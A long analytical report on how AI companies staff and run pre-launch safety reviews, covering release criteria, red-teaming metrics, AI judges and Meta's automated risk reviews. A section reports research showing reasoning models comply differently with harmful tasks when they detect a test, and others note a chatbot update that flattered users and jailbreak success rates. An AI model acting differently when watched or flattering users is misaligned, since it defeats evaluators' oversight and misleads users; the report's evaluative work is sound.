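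Meta uses some of this language, teaching employees that they are the first line of defence against privacy risks. Protti's organisation resembles a second line, and Meta's internal audit department checks how well the whole programme works. For an AI launch, the product team would be the first line, the reviewing body the second, and an auditor who later checks whether reviewers read the files they approved would be the third. Jonas Schuett argued in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that AI developers could use the model to find gaps in their coverage of risks. The model makes it easy to notice when a company has hundreds of reviewers but nobody assigned to check their work.

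The model's record in banking is discouraging. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. The commission found that responsibilities had become blurred, and that risk and compliance officers had lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015), Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto added that the second line often lacked both independence and the skills to understand what it was checking. They proposed counting outside auditors and supervisors as a fourth line.

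Those weaknesses could easily recur at an AI company. With three lines, each group is also tempted to rely on the others. A product team may test carelessly because it expects reviewers to catch its mistakes, while the reviewers trust the tests because the team owns the risk. Embedded reviewers don't clearly belong to either of the first two lines. If one of Microsoft's champions helps to design a safeguard and then advises that it is good enough, the same person has done the work of both. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which had promoted the model, dropped "defence" from its name in 2020 and put more weight on cooperation between the lines. This change addresses the complaint about rigid departments but not the one about status.

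### Skills and numbers

A reviewing body needs people with different skills. Someone has to understand the model well enough to notice that a test measured the wrong thing. Someone else has to attack the product to find its weaknesses, and a statistician should be able to say what can be concluded from 2,000 replies with no problems. The body also needs lawyers and privacy specialists who know the rules in each country. For some launches, it needs a clinician, a child-development specialist or a Tamil speaker. A less obvious skill is writing conditions that engineers can carry out, such as "end role-play when a user says they are under eighteen" rather than "reduce the risk of emotional dependence."

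Training can spread some of this knowledge. More than 3,000 engineers attended Microsoft's workshops on the risks of AI agents, and in 2026 Microsoft introduced separate courses on responsible AI for different roles. Training improves the first line, but the company still has to hire or borrow the rarer specialists.

The number of reviewers a company needs depends on how many launches it has and how many hours each review takes. In an invented example, each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for reviews after holidays, training and meetings. The company does 450 deep reviews a year, about as many as Microsoft's yearly Sensitive Use cases, at 40 hours each, and 30,000 light reviews at 5 hours each.

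| Type of review | Reviews a year | Hours each | Total hours | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 450 | 40 | 18,000 | 12 |
| Light | 30,000 | 5 | 150,000 | 100 |

The light reviews take up almost nine-tenths of the staff's time. Adding an hour to each would require 20 more people, whereas doubling the time for every deep review would require only 12. A company that wants to save money will therefore look first at the light reviews, and it could spend a small part of the savings on much better scrutiny of its most dangerous products.

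Twelve reviewers are also too few for the deep reviews, because they could keep up without delays only if launches arrived evenly. If 90 of the 450 arrive in the month before the company's annual product event, they will need 3,600 hours of review. Twelve reviewers have 1,500 hours in a month, so the last team in the queue will wait well over a month. Managers will then press for quicker reviews just when the most prominent products are in the queue. Planning for reviewers to be busy 80 per cent of the time raises the number needed to 15. Even a team of 15 may have only one specialist in child safety, so every launch for children would have to wait while that person is on holiday.

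These figures count reviewers, not everyone who works on safety or privacy. If Meta's 3,000 privacy employees each spent 1,500 hours a year on reviews, they would have nearly 270 hours for each of its roughly 16,800 yearly reviews. But many of them build privacy tools, handle incidents or deal with regulators. The headcount that companies publish is therefore a poor measure of how closely anyone examines a launch. The number of reviews per reviewer would be more informative.

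### What interviews with practitioners found

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations about their work on responsible AI. Many said the work began only after bad publicity or outside pressure, and that their employers didn't count it when assessing performance. People did it on top of their regular jobs. They wanted it to become part of ordinary processes, with clear responsibility and rewards.

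Two years later, Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues published *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They found three main obstacles to this work. Companies organised their work around launches, so concerns that might delay a launch were unwelcome. Companies also rewarded measurable results, and ethics workers can rarely measure the harm they prevent. The third obstacle was frequent reorganisation, which broke up the relationships that told ethics workers whom to ask and who would listen. Because these workers had little formal authority, they had to rely on persuasion and took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem. The risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

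Engineers outside ethics teams reported similar limits. David Widder, Derrick Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who make software and interviewed 21 for *It's about power* (2023). Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns, and fear for their jobs or immigration status held some of them back.

These studies have small samples, and people with a grievance may be more willing to be interviewed. None measured whether products turned out safer where reviewers had more authority. The studies also mostly describe a time when responsible AI work was newer and many companies had no launch gate for it. With a formal gate, reviewers have less persuading to do because the product team has to come to them. But the competitive pressure that Rao and colleagues reported in 2026 remains.

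### Closures, reorganisations and the case for embedding

Companies soon went further than the reshuffles that Ali's interviewees complained about. In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethicists who studied possible harms of its products. Two months later, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off most of the team that studied the fairness of its algorithms. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, had led that team.

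Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to seven. In a recording that Platformer obtained, a Microsoft executive told the team that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing hard to get the new models to customers quickly, and that the team's work would move into the product teams. Later that year Meta split up its Responsible AI team and sent most of its members to the group building generative AI products. In January 2024 Google divided its Responsible Innovation team, which had checked projects against the company's AI Principles, and moved much of it to the trust and safety department.

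These cases differ in what the companies lost. Twitter's team mainly did research. Microsoft lost a team that helped designers foresee harm but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which ran the central reviews. Google's team had reviewed projects, so the effect there depends on whether its successors kept the same authority. Counting all of these as closed review bodies would exaggerate the damage, but losing advisers can weaken a review even when it is still required, because problems reach the reviewers later and after they have become more serious.

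The companies defend moving reviewers into product groups by arguing that an ethicist who sits with the engineers can influence hundreds of small decisions, while a central team writes a report that few people read. The argument is plausible, and it fits practitioners' own wish to make responsible AI part of ordinary work, but it is a better case for adding embedded staff than for abolishing the central team. Reviewers who move to a product group learn more about the product, but they usually also report to a manager who wants to launch it. A company could test the argument by comparing, before and after such a move, how many failures reviewers missed and how many launches they changed or delayed.

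Meta gave a different justification in October 2025, when it cut jobs in its risk organisation. Protti told employees that the company had moved from individual manual reviews to a more consistent, automated process and no longer needed as many people in some areas. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reported that Meta didn't say how many jobs it cut. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported that it cut more than 100 and merged several compliance teams, including the data protection officer's office, into one organisation run from London. The affected teams seem to have been the ones responsible for complying with Meta's 2019 privacy settlement, under which outside auditors examine the company every other year until 2039.

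A hundred people would be about 3 per cent of Meta's 3,000 privacy staff, if they all belonged to that group. Their roles matter more than the percentage. Meta lost little if they mostly approved features such as spelling correctors, but software trained on past decisions may not replace people who knew why an earlier team had refused a feature. The merger raises a separate question about the data protection officer, because EU law requires the officer to report directly to the highest level of management and forbids the company to give instructions on how to do the job. A shared office doesn't break those rules, provided that the officer still reports directly to that level.

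OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026 is the hardest to judge, since the company disputes what happened. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity, and argued that no single team now had a full view of the risks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that the work is divided by subject. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

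Dividing the work this way may improve each assessment, because a biologist no longer has to wait for a general team to understand the biology. The difficulty comes with a product that poses several moderate risks at once, such as an assistant that can search medical records, write code and send messages. Even if each specialist found the risk in their own field acceptable, somebody would still have to judge the combination. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, has the Safety Advisory Group advise on whether the remaining risks are acceptable. With the specialists spread across several teams, the group now has to do more to combine their assessments, and the chief executive still chooses its members for one-year terms.

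## Setting criteria and testing the product against them

A reviewer with the authority to stop a launch still needs grounds for doing so. If the company hasn't written down what it considers unacceptable, the reviewer has only a sense of unease to set against the product team's launch date. A *release criterion* is a requirement for what a product must or must not do in order to launch, along with how the company will check. It works best if the reviewer and the product team agree on it before anyone sees a test result.

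### From a principle to a criterion

Companies usually start from principles. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists six, including "AI systems should perform reliably and safely." No product team would object to that, and hardly any product could clearly fail it. To make it usable, someone has to name the harm, the people affected, a measure, a threshold and the evidence that counts. For the invented chatbot that remembers its users, the result might look like this:

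| Part | Criterion for the memory feature |
|---|---|
| Harm | The chatbot stores a diagnosis without asking and later reveals it to someone else |
| People affected | Users who mention an illness in passing, especially on a shared device |
| Measure | Share of test conversations about illness that leave a health note the user did not approve |
| Threshold | Below 1 in 1,000, in every language the feature supports |
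| Evidence | At least 3,000 conversations per language, chosen by people outside the product team and run on the version due for release |

Leaving out any of these parts makes the criterion easier to pass without making the product safer. A team that picks its threshold after the test will tend to pick one the product has already met, and results from last month's version may not hold for this month's. The unit of counting also matters, because if 0.1 per cent of replies contain a fault, someone who receives fifty independent replies has almost a 5 per cent chance of encountering it.

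Software can do some of the work of turning rules into tests. In June 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, a free tool that breaks a written rule into a list of behaviours that people can inspect. It then generates test cases, runs them on the product and scores the answers against the rule. If the rule is vague, the tests will reflect only one guess at what its writer meant.

### Bans, limits and judgement

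Some criteria are absolute. For example, when Microsoft deploys another developer's AI application, it blocks any deployment in a restricted category. A reviewer can apply a ban on a use by reading the product's description. A ban on an output, such as a sexual image of a child, is harder to apply because testing cannot prove that an image generator will never produce one. In practice, the company has to state how much effort testers will put into looking for such images, and a single confirmed case stops the launch until someone has found and fixed the cause.

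Numerical limits suit harms that a company can tolerate occasionally, such as a wrong opening time for a shop. A company can also set thresholds for what a model can do. Google uses "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model could pose severe risks without safeguards. It recently added one for models that could systematically manipulate the people who talk to them. Google published a report with Gemini 3 on how it had tested the model against these levels and why it considered the release safe.

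Other questions need judgement. Microsoft's new policy on sensitive interactions requires product teams to discourage human-like behaviour in chatbots and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. Nobody can determine by counting when a kind reply to a lonely person becomes entangling. The company can still name who decides, collect examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, and record the reasons so that the next team reaches the same answer. Giving replies a "warmth score" would only move the judgement into the scoring instructions, where fewer people would notice it.

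Criteria that limit harm should also limit refusals of harmless requests, since a product that refuses everything would pass any safety test. Suppose an image generator receives a million requests a day, of which 100 seek something seriously harmful. A lenient filter stops 90 of these and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest, or about 5,000 requests. A strict filter stops 99 and wrongly blocks 2 per cent, or about 20,000. The strict filter refuses nearly 1,700 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. That may be justified to prevent sexual images of children, but not to prevent crude jokes. Wrongful refusals can also fall on particular groups, such as patients who ask about breast cancer or teachers preparing a lesson on genocide.

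### How Microsoft tested its image models

Microsoft's account of MAI-Image-1, released in autumn 2025, shows how a company can build up evidence in stages. The team named three main concerns: explicit violence, nudity and child safety. It removed such material from the training data to make the model less likely to learn to draw it, then tested the raw model without filters. Some toxic or cleverly disguised prompts produced harmful images, as they do with nearly all unfiltered generators. This test is useful because it shows what users could get if the filters failed.

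The team next switched on filters that check both the user's prompt and the finished image, and ran Microsoft's internal collections of hostile prompts. Most of the images that still needed a closer look were mild or ambiguous, and the team added detectors for them. It then tried the improved filters on a public benchmark, whose test prompts Microsoft had not written. This was a sensible check, because the team had just adjusted its filters to pass its own tests and couldn't learn much by running them again. The filters blocked further images, and Microsoft describes the remaining cases as highly ambiguous.

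The last step was a review of child safety. The model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". Microsoft considered the risk minor but made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would block some harmless pictures. The choice seems reasonable, but Microsoft does not say how many harmless pictures it was willing to block, so an outsider can't tell whether the team applied a limit or used its judgement at the time.

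For MAI-Image-2, released in spring 2026, Microsoft used the same filters and a testing platform built for the product. People also reviewed more than 2,000 images, as described earlier. The filters blocked all sexualised or exploitative images of children, and Microsoft rated the model's risk as low. It still ran another evaluation before offering the model to outside developers, and added safeguards in response to the results, including stricter filtering of images of children. When it put the model into Bing Image Creator, a consumer product, it added software that inspects each finished picture.

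Microsoft describes most of these results in words such as "low" and "very small". Without the thresholds and counts, a reader can't tell whether the models passed comfortably or narrowly.

### What a clean result can prove

As the earlier calculation for 2,000 replies showed, a product that passes every test can still fail many times in use. The *rule of three* is a statistical shortcut for such calculations. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence.

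Setting the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 2,000 tests, the limit is again 0.15 per cent, or up to 1,500 failures in a million daily uses. The true number could also be zero, since the rule gives only the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean result.

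| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The rule is also why the criterion for the memory feature required 3,000 conversations, the smallest number that can support a limit of 1 in 1,000. One failure among them would raise the highest plausible failure rate to about 1 in 630. The team would then have to fix the fault or run more tests, and would also be tempted to reclassify the failure as "ambiguous".

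People can't do all of this by hand. At thirty seconds an image, one reviewer would need 250 hours for 30,000 images and 25,000 hours for three million, which is more than sixteen years of work at the 1,500 hours a year assumed earlier.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If a team runs 100 prompts twenty times each, it has 2,000 replies but may have learned about only 100 situations. In the worst case, where each prompt either always fails or never does, the limit is 3 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent.

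It also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is usually the weaker assumption. Users misspell words, switch languages halfway through a sentence and return to the same worry every night for a month. Passing the tests in English is weak evidence that the product works well in Tamil. Even a representative sample can contain too few people from a small group. If 5 per cent of users are teenagers, only 100 of the 2,000 tests will represent them, and the limit for teenagers is again about 3 per cent. A company can give such groups a larger share of the tests than their share of users. It can also draw prompts from past conversations with names removed, though this reduces privacy somewhat. This isn't possible for a new feature, which has no past conversations.

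### What red teaming can and cannot measure

Red teamers deliberately look for the rare input that makes a product misbehave rather than testing ordinary use, and one success can justify a new safeguard. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and AI agents. Google supplements these exercises with automated attacks. For the agent in its Chrome browser, security researchers write a varied set of attacks and a language model generates more from them. Google has also built an enclosed imitation of the web to test agents without endangering real websites.

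The number of exercises shows that Google has a standing team and uses it often. It does not show how long each exercise lasted, which products it covered, how many serious faults the testers found or whether anyone fixed them before launch. An exercise might be an afternoon testing one feature or a month testing a new model. The companies also count different things, so Google's 350 exercises cannot be compared with Microsoft's 100 operations.

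Companies often summarise red teaming with an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts judged to have produced forbidden behaviour. Microsoft warns that its own researchers found significant validity gaps in such metrics. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including that testers count attempts differently. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests and a rival method on 31 per cent, but their attack had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

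This matters to a company that compares its product before and after adding a filter. If testers made fifty attempts per request the first time and ten the second, the attacks' success rate could fall even if the filter did nothing. It also matters because users can be persistent, and a test that allows one attempt per request will underestimate what a determined teenager can get from a chatbot in an evening. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, fifty times each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests, compared with 31 per cent in an earlier study that tried each request once. The best of seventeen specialised attacks in that earlier study reached 88 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the two studies scored replies differently and the repeated requests used a setting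 that made replies unusually random.

Some of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work and a request for tips on adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, the researchers considered one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A company that used such a list would get an alarming score and might respond by blocking ordinary questions.

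Red teams can also overlook faults that appear without an attack. The ChatGPT update that flattered its users did so in everyday conversation, so a tester trying to extract weapon instructions could have worked for weeks without considering the flattery a problem.

### Automated evaluations and AI judges

Once a red team has found a fault, engineers can turn it into an automated evaluation and rerun it whenever the product changes. Microsoft's RAMPART, released in May 2026, lets engineers do this for AI agents. Such tests are easy to repeat and help in comparing versions, but they cover only the problems that somebody thought to include. If the product team can see the questions, it may also fix the product's answers to those questions but not to similar ones. The reviewing body can reduce this risk by withholding part of the test set from the product team.

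Someone or something must also score the answers. Simple software can check whether an agent sent an email without permission, but it can't tell whether a reply to a grieving person was cruel. Companies therefore use *AI judges*, language models with instructions to rate another system's output. Judges make mistakes, and their mistakes distort the measured failure rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

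Here *a* is the true failure rate, *t* is the share of bad replies that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and a judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's replies. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, one appears to fail 60 per cent of the time and the other 46 per cent. Such differences occur in practice. Some judges often labelled answers as harmful when they were written in a cautious style peculiar to one version of Anthropic's Claude.

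The distortion is worse when failures are rare, as they should be shortly before a launch. Suppose that 1 per cent of a chatbot's replies are bad, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 replies, it flags 90 bad ones and 198 good ones, a total of 288, so the measured failure rate is 2.9 per cent. If engineers then halve the true failure rate, the judge flags 244 replies, and the measured rate falls by only 15 per cent. The company can correct for this by having people read all the flagged replies and a random sample of the others. The sample must be large, since only about one unflagged reply in a thousand is bad.

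Checking an LLM judge against human ratings is also difficult because people can reasonably disagree, for example about whether a joke is demeaning. If the company makes each rater choose one answer, it may favour a judge that imitates arbitrary choices. Experiments in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compared the usual ways of choosing a judge with a method that allows for several correct ratings. The judge chosen in the usual way performed 34 per cent worse. One remedy is to let raters mark every answer they would accept, although this takes more of their time.

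### When a model detects a test

All these methods assume that the product behaves the same way in a test as it does with users. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, checked this assumption on three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The two Microsoft researchers prepared 150 pairs of harmful tasks. For example, the model had to forge a transcript from a real university such as Stanford in one version, and from "Test University" in the other. All three models complied more often with the obviously fictional version. The gap was largest for QwQ, which carried out 70 per cent of the fictional tasks and 36 per cent of the realistic ones.

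Tests with invented names could therefore make a product look more dangerous than it is, but the researchers also found evidence that signs of a test can make a model more careful. They located the internal activity that accompanied remarks such as "the user might be testing me" and altered the models to weaken it. One model, Qwen3, then carried out 42 per cent of the realistic harmful tasks, up from 20 per cent. The same change made QwQ slightly safer. Because the direction of the effect depends on the model, a company can't apply one standard correction to its test results.

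The experiments used short, artificial tasks and models much weaker than today's, so the percentages probably don't carry over to current products. The problem is hard to avoid, because QwQ's replies to a widely used public safety test showed signs of recognising an evaluation about 23 per cent of the time. Testers can use realistic names and websites, vary the wording and remove obvious clues. They can also compare the results with what monitoring finds after release. If the product behaves worse with users than it did in testing, the tests may have been too easy to recognise.

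### Clinicians, users and outside testers

Microsoft combined several kinds of evidence to review Copilot Health. The review began with two main risks: the assistant might rely on unreliable sources, and it might answer before it knew enough. Microsoft illustrates the second risk with a user who asks about calf pain but doesn't mention a recent long-haul flight. Calf pain after such a flight can be a sign of a blood clot, so a factually correct answer about muscle strain could be dangerous.

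Clinical and safety experts helped design large automated tests of whether answers were safe, accurate and helpful. Members of the public and the more than 250 clinicians assessed clarity, tone, helpfulness and overall safety, while red teamers looked for unusual cases. Microsoft also had the assistant ask follow-up questions, selected sources using criteria published by the US National Academy of Medicine, and added answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. Before the limited US release, separate research with people from different social and economic backgrounds explored what users expected.

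Clinicians and members of the public notice different things. A clinician will recognise a wrong dose, but may describe symptoms more completely than a frightened patient would. Members of the public leave out details such as the flight, as real users do, but may rate a fluent but wrong answer highly. User research can mislead in a similar way, since people who tried the flattering ChatGPT update liked it. None of these methods, as Microsoft describes them, would show whether someone who used the assistant at home delayed going to hospital. That requires a longer study that follows people after the conversation.

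The large number of clinicians does not show how much they tested. They made about 1,000 assessments if each assessed four conversations, or about 10,000 if each assessed forty. Microsoft doesn't publish the number of assessments, the pass mark or how often the clinicians disagreed. Disagreement would be especially informative, because when half the clinicians consider an answer unsafe, someone needs to decide whether it is acceptable rather than average their ratings.

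Testers from outside the company bring skills it lacks and have less reason to please its managers. Before releasing Gemini 3, Google obtained assessments from firms including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, and gave the UK AI Security Institute early access. Microsoft has agreements with that institute and its US counterpart under which evaluators with national security expertise can examine its models. Microsoft also funds 18 university laboratories on six continents to study AI safety and security, and doesn't restrict how they spend the money. Outside testers still depend on the access they get. A firm that has one week with a model can't assess the memory, filters and age checks that the company adds afterwards. A firm that hopes for another contract may also soften its conclusions.

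### When the criteria themselves are wrong

A product can pass every test and still be unsafe if the company has defined "safe" badly. In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. According to the Reuters story, republished by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversation. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable but permitted remarks about a child's attractiveness. They also allowed chatbots to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, as an exception to the ban on hate speech.

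For each limit, the document gave concrete examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, which testers need. It suggested answering a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of the singer holding an enormous fish. But precise examples also make a bad rule easy to apply. The rules on children seem to be based on the wording of a reply and the child's age, without regard to how an affectionate chatbot might affect a child.

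Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. A company would normally cite approval by several departments as a safeguard in its own defence. The reporting does not show whether nobody read all the examples, each department checked only its own concerns, or the approvers knew of the passages and accepted them.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said the company's policies prohibit content that sexualises children, but acknowledged that it had enforced them inconsistently. Meta removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. It had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to share the new version. The document included a caveat that its standards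 did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, but this is a weak defence because whatever a company calls acceptable becomes the standard its product has to meet.

In a letter to Meta that September, US senator Markey (2025) asked whether the company's red teamers used the document. If they did, a tester who followed it would have recorded a romantic conversation with a child as a pass, as would an AI judge with the same instructions, and Meta could have reported an excellent score. Contractors who used the standards in training would also have taught the chatbot to behave that way, and testing can't expose an error that the training, the tests and the judges all share.

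In February 2026, Damon McCoy, a computer science expert, told a New Mexico court that internal documents showed Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing, as Hughes (2026) reports in *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*. On the same day, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported on a test that found a serious fault before release. Managers also need to act on criteria and test results. A filing in the same case alleges that Mark Zuckerberg let minors use AI companions despite staff warnings, according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*.

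A company can test its criteria much as it tests its products. Suppose a standard contains 1,000 examples of acceptable replies, ten of which are indefensible. Someone who reads 300 at random has about a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and the reading takes five hours at a minute each. The readers should include people who did not write the standard and specialists in the groups it affects, such as child psychologists. They should concentrate on the replies the company permits, because product testers will not flag those.

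## Automating routine reviews

Most launches that reach a reviewing body are routine. In the staffing example, 30,000 light reviews took up almost nine-tenths of the reviewers' time, and many of them would have covered the same few points, such as how long the company keeps the data and whether children can open the feature. Companies have a good reason to automate these reviews. The risk is greater when software approves a launch than when it fills in a form and leaves the decision to a person, because the software's approval may be the last check before the public gets the product.

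### What software can take over

Software can do at least some of the work in five parts of a review. For the invented chatbot that remembers its users, it might do the following:

| Part of the review | With fixed rules | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in the form | Copy the age limit and permissions from the release settings | Draft a description from the design documents |
| Matching the proposal to legal requirements | Add the health-data requirements if the team ticks "health" | Flag that "wellness notes" probably means health data |
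| Scanning code | Block code that sends notes to an unapproved database | Flag code that might let advertisers infer an illness |
| Checking safeguards | Confirm that deleted notes disappear by the deadline | Hold test conversations to see whether the chatbot asks before it stores a diagnosis |
| Issuing a decision | Approve if the launch meets every listed requirement | Approve if the remaining risk seems low |

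A fixed rule, written in advance, gives the same result for the same facts. Anyone can read it, and an auditor can find every launch it affected. Microsoft's automatic routing, which selects requirements based on employees' answers to factual questions, appears to use fixed rules. But a fixed rule can't account for a fact that nobody thought to ask about. A language model can interpret a loosely written proposal and may identify something the form left out. However, it may also give a different answer when the team rewords the proposal, and its explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

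In the first four parts, a person can still correct a mistake before launch, but some mistakes are more likely to be corrected than others. If software drafts the form, the product team will probably fix an error that creates extra work and may overlook one that saves it work. Tools can reduce this problem by asking the team questions instead of answering for it. *Privy* (2025) describes a tool by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues that takes people with little privacy expertise through a product's capabilities and then the privacy risks that could follow from them.

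Finding those risks is harder than filling in the form. In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 73 privacy assessments that US federal agencies had published. They gave each model a system's description without the experts' analysis and asked for up to ten privacy risks and ten remedies. Another model then compared the answers with the experts'. GPT-5.4 mini, the best overall, found on average 42 per cent of the risks the experts had recorded, and 44 per cent of the risks it listed matched one of theirs. As a baseline, pairing each system with the experts' analysis of a different one, chosen at random, gave about 19 per cent on both measures.

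The models missed about 30 per cent of the risks of break-ins and unauthorised access, but 91 per cent of those concerning people's ability to see, correct or challenge information about themselves. All five models were small or old, and the researchers used them without customising them, so a company with a current model and a tailored process would probably do better. Some unmatched answers may also be real risks that the experts overlooked. Still, a product manager who sees a list with sensible remarks about encryption may think it thorough and not notice that it leaves out how a user could get a false record corrected.

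### Meta's plan and the dispute over it

Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's privacy reviews and its "integrity" reviews, which cover issues including violent content and falsehoods. According to the market research firm EMARKETER, the technology news site The Information reported in February 2025 that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches. In March, Michel Protti wrote to employees that the company was "empowering product teams". The new process spread through April and May.

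*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), published on 31 May, reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments, according to internal documents obtained by NPR, the US public radio network. A product team would complete a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" that identified risk areas and set requirements. The team itself would then verify that it had met those requirements. Previously, an update could not reach users until risk assessors approved it. People would still review some projects, for example if the risks were new or the team wanted advice, but no longer by default. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, youth risk and integrity.

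Several current and former employees objected. Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, supported some automation but said that taking it too far would hurt quality. Krieger said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch, and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more harm. Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating because outsiders examine every Meta launch and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

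Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She argued that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI because there is a limit to how much people can do, but that people must also check the systems.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes a company statement saying the technology added "consistency and predictability to low-risk decisions". Meta neither confirmed nor denied the details of NPR's report.

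Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that NPR's account was a mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. According to Sherman, people had looked at the decisions they were already making, written down the parts they could settle in advance, and had software apply them. For example, software could apply a set of rules on deleting data to a new product before a final human review. It would send people any issue it flagged or had no rule for. According to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*, Sherman described the tool in a LinkedIn post that June as a way to save experts' time by flagging the legal and policy requirements that apply to a product.

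Sherman also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. Sherman's statement that AI isn't making the decision and NPR's report that most launches no longer get a human review can both be true. If people write a rule in January and software uses it to clear a launch in June, people made the general decision, but nobody considered that particular launch.

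A change to a product for young people can also be low-risk, such as a new button colour in an app for teenagers. To judge Meta's assurance, an outsider would need to know how the company identifies a low-risk launch and how often its auditors disagree with that classification. Neither NPR's report nor Sherman's conversation with IAPP gives an error rate or the size of the audits.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, rejected the whole approach. Writing for EPIC in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that a risk assessment must consider who will use a product, how it could affect them and what unexpected uses they might find, which a technical check can't establish. They also argue that AI reproduces patterns and so can't identify new risks, and that a system trained on Meta's past decisions would learn the company's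 past tolerance for harm. They add that executives remain accountable for the policies they set, whatever software they use, and that automation removes employees who might have resisted or become whistleblowers. EPIC wants the law to make companies publish their assessments.

Meta planned an exception for the European Union, where, according to an internal announcement, its European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions and oversight for products and user data. The exception may reflect legal obligations more than doubts about the software. It could also provide an easy way to test the software, by comparing the instant decision a feature gets in the United States with the result of its human review in Ireland.

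### From privacy review to Risk Review

Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 and gave automation as the reason. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports that AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and that people would still review products and updates with high or novel risk. The article also cites reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing down product development. If so, faster review was part of the purpose of the new process.

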